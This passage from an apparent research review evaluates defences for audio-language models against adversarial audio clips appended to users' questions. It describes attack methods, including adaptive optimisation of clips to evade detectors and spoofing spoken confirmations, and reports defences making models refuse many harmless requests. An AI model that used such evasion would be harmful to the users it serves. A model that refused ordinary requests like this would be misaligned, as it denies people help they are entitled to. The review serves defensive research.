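Against appended clips, CADV might catch a spoken instruction in a strange voice, which the reminders on Qwen2-Audio did nothing to stop. It would probably let birdsong or music through, because those clips contain no command to transcribe. Reminders did weaken the wordless clips, so a system could combine one with CADV, but none of these studies tested the combination, and an attacker who included the reminder during optimisation might defeat it. The separation model would also face a different task, since the clip follows the user's voice instead of overlapping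 it.

### Adaptive attacks and the cost to ordinary use

Only the attention detector was tested against an adaptive attack. The next table lists the kind of attack used in each test and what was measured on harmless input.

| Defence | Attack in the test | Adaptive attack | Measured on harmless input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder and worked examples | Appended clips | No | Nothing |
| Llama Guard 3 | Appended clips | No | Nothing |
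| Compression and noise | Appended clips | No | Nothing |
| Warning prompt | AudioHijack | No | Nothing |
| Self-reflection | AudioHijack | No | False alarms |
| Masking and WaveGuard | AudioHijack | No | Separation from normal audio |
| Attention detector | AudioHijack | Yes, mild | Precision |
| CADV | Overlapping commands | No | False alarms in six settings |

None of the tests on appended clips measured the defences' downsides for ordinary users. This matters most for the reminder and worked examples, which had a substantial effect on some clips, so a developer might adopt them. At the strengths tested, compression and noise did so little against appended clips that their downsides hardly matter.

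Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem when attacks are rare. The table gives the expected results for two of the detectors if 100 of every 100,000 recordings are adversarial. The attention detector's false-alarm rate can't be worked out from its published precision and recall alone, so the calculation assumes that its test contained equal numbers of normal and adversarial cases.

| Detector | Attacks caught, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 99,900 |
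|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 28 | about 4,000 |
| Attention detector | 93 | about 1,900 |
| Attention detector, adaptive attack | 69 | about 7,700 |

Under these assumptions, the attention detector would produce about 20 false alarms for every attack it caught, and more than 100 if the attacker adapted. Users might accept this if an alarm only makes the assistant ask for confirmation before sending an email. If an alarm discards the user's question, the defence would deny service to far more people than the attacker does.

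## Defences built for audio jailbreaks in general

Since 2025, several research teams have built defences specifically for audio-language models. Most aim to stop users from obtaining prohibited content, either by making the model refuse more readily or by blocking a recording before the model answers it. These defences can help the attacker when a third party appends a clip to make an assistant refuse a user's innocent question, because a defence that responds to the clip by refusing produces the refusal the attacker wanted. Refusing would protect the user only against clips with other aims, such as making the assistant pass on a phishing link.

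The teams also tested mainly on recordings that contain a harmful request. The attack they tested that is most like an appended clip is AdvWave, in which a user adds computed noise to their own harmful request.

### Reading the model's internal state

A language model processes its input in a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, the hidden state, for every token. In *AEGIS*, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a jailbroken model fails to recognise a harmful request or recognises it and answers anyway. At every layer of six models, they trained a simple classifier on the hidden states to separate harmful inputs that had produced unsafe replies from harmless inputs. They also measured the probability each layer gave to words that typically begin a refusal.

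In Qwen2-Audio, the classifier separated the two groups increasingly well in the middle and late layers, but the probability of a refusal stayed near zero. The other five models showed a similar pattern. The researchers conclude that information about the risk remains in the models but doesn't lead to refusals. The classifier may also have picked up other differences between the recordings, such as how they were produced. The researchers acknowledge that their measures are only proxies.

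Their defence, AEGIS, dates from September 2026 and connects the two signals. A small network reads the hidden state of the last input token at a middle layer and calculates a risk score g between 0 and 1. If g exceeds a threshold, AEGIS changes the hidden states h in later layers:

h ← h + α · g · B( A( h ) )

A and B are small matrices trained to steer the model towards a refusal, and α sets the strength. AEGIS keeps raising α until the output meets a fixed criterion for a refusal. The model's original weights stay the same.

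Liao and colleagues tested AEGIS on three collections of audio jailbreaks, using Llama Guard 3 to judge the replies. Without a defence, the six models gave unsafe replies in 17.9% of cases on average. AEGIS reduced this to 0.4% when it was trained on other recordings from the collection under test, and to 2.6% when that collection was left out of training. The 2.6% figure is the better guide to unfamiliar attacks, but some individual results were worse. Voxtral-Small still gave unsafe replies to 13.2% of recordings from one collection left out of training, compared with 22.8% without a defence.

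None of the three collections consists of appended clips, and they may contain little optimised sound of any kind. One is the "Origin" part of AJailBench, with 1,490 recordings. In *Audio Jailbreak*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a base set of 1,495 spoken prompts for that benchmark and a separate set with computed distortions. "Origin" is close in size to the base set, which suggests that AEGIS was tested on undistorted recordings. The other two collections include multilingual requests and conversations between several speakers. Liao and colleagues say they did not test attacks aimed at AEGIS itself.

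AEGIS might do nothing when an innocent question is followed by altered birdsong, because the audio contains no harmful request for the risk score to detect. If the score did rise, AEGIS would make the model refuse. Llama Guard 3 would probably classify both outcomes as safe, as it did with the appended clips, so the unsafe rate doesn't measure whether the user got an answer.

AEGIS also made the models refuse more harmless prompts, as measured on a spoken version of XSTest, which tests for exaggerated caution. The table gives the share of prompts refused, calculated from the published changes.

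| Model | No defence | AEGIS, collection included in training | AEGIS, collection left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10.8% | 21.2% | 20.9% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 11.6% | 14.0% | 21.5% |
| VITA-1.5 | 12.0% | 12.5% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 36.8% | 46.1% | 42.1% |
| Ultravox v0.5 | 26.8% | 34.3% | 28.1% |
| Voxtral-Small | 3.2% | 10.9% | 12.8% |
| Average | 16.9% | 23.2% | 23.8% |

Liao and colleagues describe the average rise of 6.3 percentage points in the refusal rate as marginal, but the rate almost doubled for Gemma 4 E4B and more than tripled for Voxtral-Small. XSTest is deliberately difficult, so everyday questions would probably cause fewer mistaken refusals.

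### A protective sound and other pushes towards refusal

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ALMGuard*, turned the attacker's method around. They computed one fixed perturbation that makes a model more likely to refuse jailbreaks, and added it to the spectrogram of every recording the model receives:

min over δ of the average over jailbreak recordings of L( M( S + m ⊙ δ ), refusal )

S is the recording's spectrogram, δ the protective change and ⊙ multiplication entry by entry. The mask m limits the change to a few frequency bands. To choose them, the researchers gave each band f the score

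s_f = g_f(refusal) / ( g_f(speech) + ε )

The numerator measures how strongly the band affects the model's tendency to refuse, and the denominator measures how strongly it affects speech recognition. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Bands with high scores can carry the protective change with little harm to speech recognition.

In tests by Jin and colleagues, ALMGuard reduced the average attack success rate to 4.6% across four models and six attacks. AdvWave succeeded 3.1% of the time on Qwen2-Audio with ALMGuard in place. They also report strong robustness to adaptive attacks. The AdvWave result is the most relevant evidence from a defence inside the model, because they describe AdvWave as appending a noise segment. But they define the problem in terms of malicious instructions, which excludes an innocent question followed by somebody else's clip.

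They support their claim about unseen attacks with a theorem. If they measure the average loss on n jailbreak recordings, then with probability at least 1 − α the true average loss exceeds the measured one by no more than

√( ln(2/α) / 2n )

The loss lies between 0 and 1, so the margin is about 0.06 for 500 recordings and α = 5%. The theorem requires a perturbation chosen independently of those recordings, but ALMGuard optimises its perturbation on them. Calculating the bound on fresh recordings would solve that problem. The theorem also assumes that future attacks come from the same distribution as the sample, which may not hold when an attacker designs a clip to defeat the defence.

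*SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a fixed direction v to the model's hidden states during a reply, so that h becomes h + αv. Earlier work on text models calculated such directions by comparing harmful and harmless requests. When Lin and colleagues did this with speech, attacks on Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio succeeded more often than with no defence. They therefore took the direction from written refusals and removed the part that overlaps with the model's internal patterns for safe questions.

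A developer can also retrain the model. *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection* (2025) describes RRS, a fine-tuning method for plain harmful questions in audio, and warns that jailbreaks and adversarial attacks may remain a risk.

Liao and colleagues retrained several of these defences on their own data and compared them on Qwen2-Audio. The first three columns give the unsafe rate on each of the three collections, and the last gives the rise in refusals of harmless prompts, in percentage points.

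| Defence | AJailBench | JALMBench | SACRED-Bench | Extra refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 16.7% | 42.5% | 0 |
| RRS | 11.6% | 26.3% | 38.7% | 11.3 |
| ALMGuard | 13.1% | 22.7% | 43.6% | 12.0 |
| SARSteer | 4.4% | 6.1% | 26.9% | 41.6 |
| Defensive prompt | 9.7% | 27.0% | 33.9% | 12.0 |
| Transcribe first | 12.2% | 31.1% | 3.2% | 1.4 |
| AEGIS, collection left out | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 5.3 |

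ALMGuard gave no protection on these collections, although it had performed well in its developers' tests. The results may not conflict, because the collections differ from the attacks in the original tests, and the competing team that retrained ALMGuard may not have got its best performance. They show that a defence's success against one family of audio attacks is weak evidence that it will work against another, and the same caution applies to using AEGIS against appended clips.

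Transcribing the audio first turns an end-to-end model into a cascaded system. On two of the collections, where the harmful request survives in the transcript, this did little or made matters worse. It might still be the best of these options against a clip made from birdsong, because the language model would receive only the user's words, but Liao and colleagues did not test this. An attacker could also target the recogniser, as with the sounds that silenced Whisper. The assistant would also lose the ability to identify a song.

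*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys further defences, including adversarial training, in which developers train a model on perturbed recordings, and switching off the neurons that respond most to attacks. Developers could use adversarial training to address denial of service directly by appending adversarial clips to ordinary questions and training the model to answer normally instead of refusing. Feng and colleagues point out that training-based defences need a lot of data and computation.

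### Separate guards for sound and words

A guard model examines the recording separately from the audio-language model. Developers can add one without changing the main model, so they can also use one with a closed service.

*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, April 2026) uses two guards in parallel. SoundGuard analyses the waveform and scores it for cues such as a child's voice, a celebrity's voice or gunfire. ContentGuard transcribes the speech with Whisper and scores the transcript for risks such as fraud or harassment. Written rules then combine the scores. For example, a rule might block a recording only if its scores for a celebrity's voice and for misinformation both exceed their thresholds.

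AudioGuard classified an average of 87.1% of recordings correctly across the researchers' own benchmark and four others, compared with 74.0% for Gemini 3 and 67.2% for GPT-Audio when those models were prompted to act as judges. Its accuracy on AdvWave recordings was 95.3%, but this doesn't show that it can detect adversarial noise. The part of AudioGuard that reads only the transcript judged the safety of every AdvWave recording correctly, so the words of the harmful request were enough to identify the attack.

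A clip that a third party appends to an innocent question would probably get past both guards. The transcript of a question about boiling an egg is harmless. SoundGuard's list of dangerous sounds covers events such as explosions, screams and forced entry, but not computed perturbations. ContentGuard might label a spoken instruction as harassment, but probably only if it contained a swear word. Kang and colleagues cite the appended-clip study as related work but did not test its clips.

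AudioGuard's text classifier, which the researchers trained on labelled English data, is also much weaker in other languages. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.86 in English and between 0.56 and 0.69 in the 16 other languages. This weakness matters because foreign-language commands were among the most successful in the tests of overlapping speech.

Kang and colleagues measured an average processing time of 1.4 seconds for the guard on one graphics processor. If an assistant waited for the guard's result before replying, this delay alone would roughly match the slowest model response time that Chen, Song and colleagues assumed. The assistant could start answering before the guard finished, but then the user might hear part of the reply the attacker wanted.

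*VoiceSHIELD-Small* (Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues, March 2026) describes a smaller and much faster guard. It adds a classifier to the encoder of Whisper-small, so that one pass over the audio supports both a transcript and a safety verdict. The verdict takes 90 to 120 milliseconds on a mid-range GPU. On 947 test recordings, the guard missed 7 of 300 malicious ones and wrongly flagged 1 of 647 safe ones.

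Actors recorded these clips in English in studios, and the malicious ones contain spoken attempts to manipulate an assistant. Ranjan and colleagues have not measured how room echoes or telephone compression affect the results. Four of the seven misses had significant background noise, which suggests that detection would be harder in a real room.

The way VoiceSHIELD-Small summarises a recording may be a larger problem for appended clips. The encoder produces a vector e_t for each short stretch of sound, and the guard averages them:

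h = (1/T) Σ e_t

Whisper pads recordings to 30 seconds and produces 1,500 vectors, so a half-second clip accounts for 25 of them, or 1.7% of their average. Even if the average covered only a 6.7-second question and the clip, the clip's share would be about 7%. The encoder lets parts of a recording influence one another, so the clip's effect could be larger than its share. Ranjan and colleagues see it as an advantage that averaging reduces the influence of brief sounds, since malicious speech usually lasts for the whole utterance. Against an attacker who needs only half a second of audio, it would be a weakness.

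### What protection costs across ten models

In May 2026, Feng and colleagues compared two defences, VoiceSHIELD-Small and a defensive prompt, on ten open models. They used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, all converted to synthetic speech. Two of the attacks tried 20 versions of each request and succeeded if any version worked. One varied the voice, language and emotion, and the other altered the sound with effects such as noise, echo and compression.

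| Attack | No defence | VoiceSHIELD-Small | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request without a jailbreak | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Jailbreak spoken openly | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Role-play | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Request hidden among harmless tasks | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Best of 20 ways of speaking | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Best of 20 sound effects | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| **Harmless requests refused** | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

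VoiceSHIELD-Small nearly eliminated jailbreaks spoken openly, which resemble its training data, but had little effect on those that varied the way of speaking. The prompt protected the models against a wider range of jailbreaks, but it also made them refuse almost half of the harmless requests. Voxtral-Small refused 1 of the 100 harmless requests with no defence, 14 with VoiceSHIELD-Small and 51 with the prompt.

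The guard's false-alarm rate was much lower in its developers' test, at 0.15%. Much of the gap comes from the choice of harmless requests. Ranjan and colleagues used requests such as setting a timer, while Feng and colleagues used requests that touch on sensitive subjects, such as a short story whose main character takes heroin. Neither set shows how often a guard would interrupt someone whose question ends just as a dog barks.

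Lin and colleagues found the same dependence on the choice of questions. They paired each harmful question with a similarly worded safe one, such as how to fake a bank statement and how to obtain an official one. One defensive prompt raised Qwen2-Audio's refusal rate on the harmful questions from 62.0% to 90.0%, but also raised it on the safe ones from 21.6% to 63.6%. On a general benchmark, the rate rose only from 1.2% to 2.6%, so testing on that benchmark alone would have missed most of the increase in refusals of safe questions.

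Delay was a smaller problem. VoiceSHIELD-Small took 0.14 seconds per request. The defensive prompt made replies faster, partly because refusals are short, so faster replies can be a sign of worse service.

Feng and colleagues also found that preparing and testing 20 ways of speaking took about 75 seconds per request, compared with 12 seconds for a role-play attack. An attacker who is also the user has time for either, but the 45.8% figure has little relevance to a third party who gets one chance after each question. The researchers did not play sounds through the air, test full-duplex models or let an attacker adapt to the defences using a model's weights. Their comparison is therefore better evidence about the drawbacks of refusal-based defences than about protection from appended clips.

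### Detectors that examine the signal

Defences for speech recognisers began with the observation that adversarial recordings are often fragile. In *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2019) transcribed the first part of a recording and compared the result with the corresponding part of the full recording's transcript. The two usually match for normal speech, because the beginning of a sentence sounds the same whether or not the rest follows. They often differ for an adversarial recording, because the perturbation produces its false sentence only when the whole recording is transcribed.

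Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got round this detector by optimising a recording so that part of it and the whole of it both produced the right words. In their paper, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, they broke a series of defences whose developers had already tested them against what they considered adaptive attacks.

WaveGuard's developers reported that some of its distortions withstood an attacker who knew about them, although the adapted version did little against AudioHijack. Dompteur (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021) removes parts of the sound that people can't hear. An adaptive attacker could still fool the recogniser, but only with perturbations that listeners clearly noticed. This helps against hidden changes to a recording, but less against an appended clip, which the victim already hears as a separate sound.

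Comparing a model's output for part of a recording with its output for the whole could suit appended clips better than it suited speech recognisers. A system could compare the model's reply to the question alone with its reply to the question followed by the clip. An attacker who can only add sound after the question can't influence the reply to the question alone, so a large difference between the replies would expose the attack even if the attacker knew about the check.

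This is an inference from how the attack works, not a measured result, and it depends on cutting the recording in the right place. If the system removed only the last half second of a five-second clip, the remaining sound might still steer the model. The model would also have to answer at least twice. People often end a question with words that legitimately change the answer, such as "in Celsius".

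### Checks around the model

Some precautions belong to the voice system, not the model. For appended clips, most remain proposals without measurements.

A system could stop listening as soon as it decides that the user's turn is over. This would block clips played after that point, but not clips at the delays that Chen, Song and colleagues tested, which arrive before the microphone closes. Shortening the turn detector's wait would leave attackers less time but interrupt more users. Closing the microphone would also prevent users from interrupting a long answer by speaking, and a full-duplex assistant can't work this way.

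A stricter option is to discard everything after the user's last word before the model receives the recording. Ordinary speech detection might remove appended rain or birdsong, provided the perturbation doesn't make the detector mistake it for speech, but it would keep an appended spoken instruction. Discarding this audio would also stop the assistant from hearing sounds the user wants it to hear, for example when someone asks what bird is singing and then holds up the phone.

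One defence against appended spoken instructions is to check that the same person spoke the whole request. The closest measured example is CADV, which gave the most false alarms when several people were talking. Speech added after a question can be compared with the question directly, which should be easier than separating two voices. But half a second of speech contains little information for comparing voices. The check would also reject a request when a parent finishes a child's question, unless the device asked whether to include the second voice.

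Asking the user to confirm an action limits the damage after an attack has succeeded. It already stopped some of the AudioHijack attacks on Voxtral-Mini, although nobody had designed it as a defence. If the assistant accepts a spoken "yes", an attacker could play one through a loudspeaker, so a button or a message on a phone would be safer. People who approve many requests tend to stop reading them, so developers could reserve confirmation for payments, messages and the sharing of private data. Confirmation doesn't protect a user who receives a refusal or a false answer.

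Luo and colleagues recommend layers of defence for audio-language models. Discarding wordless sound, comparing voices and confirming actions are worth combining because each deals with something the others miss. Each layer also adds its own false alarms, so a developer would have to test the combination as well as each layer.

### What a sound test would contain

A convincing test would use universal clips, with both spoken instructions and wordless carriers, and several target outputs. A fixed refusal as the target tests denial of service, but testing whether a refusal-based defence protects anyone requires a target that is a false statement, a harmful remark or an unwanted tool call.

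The tests should use a system with a working turn detector and vary the delay in uneven steps, from zero to longer than the detector waits. People should speak the questions in rooms, and with loudspeakers and microphones, that the attacker did not use for optimisation. Researchers could first run the same clips digitally to separate the effect of the defence from that of the room.

The attacker in the test also needs to know the defence. For a detector that calculates a suspicion score s, researchers can extend the objective for appended clips:

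min over δ of the average over i, j and τ of [ L( M_D( z ), yₜ ) + λ · s( z ) ], with z = xᵢᵘ ‖τ ((x⁰ + δ) ⊗ rⱼ)

M_D is the model with its defence switched on, z is the question followed by the clip, and λ is the weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. If the defence contains a step that blocks gradients, the optimisation may fail because of that step and not because the model is protected, so researchers should also try a differentiable substitute for the step and attacks that need no gradient.

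The test needs harmless trailing sounds just as much, including doorbells, television, music, other people's remarks and the user's own afterthoughts. The most informative control is the attacker's carrier sound without the perturbation. If a detector flags normal and altered birdsong equally often, it has learned to detect birdsong rather than the perturbation. The test should include the unaltered spoken instruction for the same reason.

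If a detector raises no alarm on n harmless recordings, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 recordings without a false alarm. VoiceSHIELD-Small raised one false alarm in 647 recordings, so its true rate could be as high as about 0.7%, even for speech like that in its test.

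The main outcome should be the share of questions that the assistant answers correctly, with and without a clip and with and without the defence. Suppose the defence raises this share by G percentage points when there is an attack and lowers it by C points when there isn't. If a fraction q of questions are under attack, more people get a correct answer only when

q > C / (G + C)

A defence that restores 80 points of accuracy under attack and loses 1 point otherwise improves overall accuracy only if more than 1.2% of questions are under attack. If attackers reach one question in a thousand, the loss would have to stay below 0.08 points. A developer may reasonably accept a larger loss to prevent document theft or unauthorised payments, which do more harm than a wrong answer.
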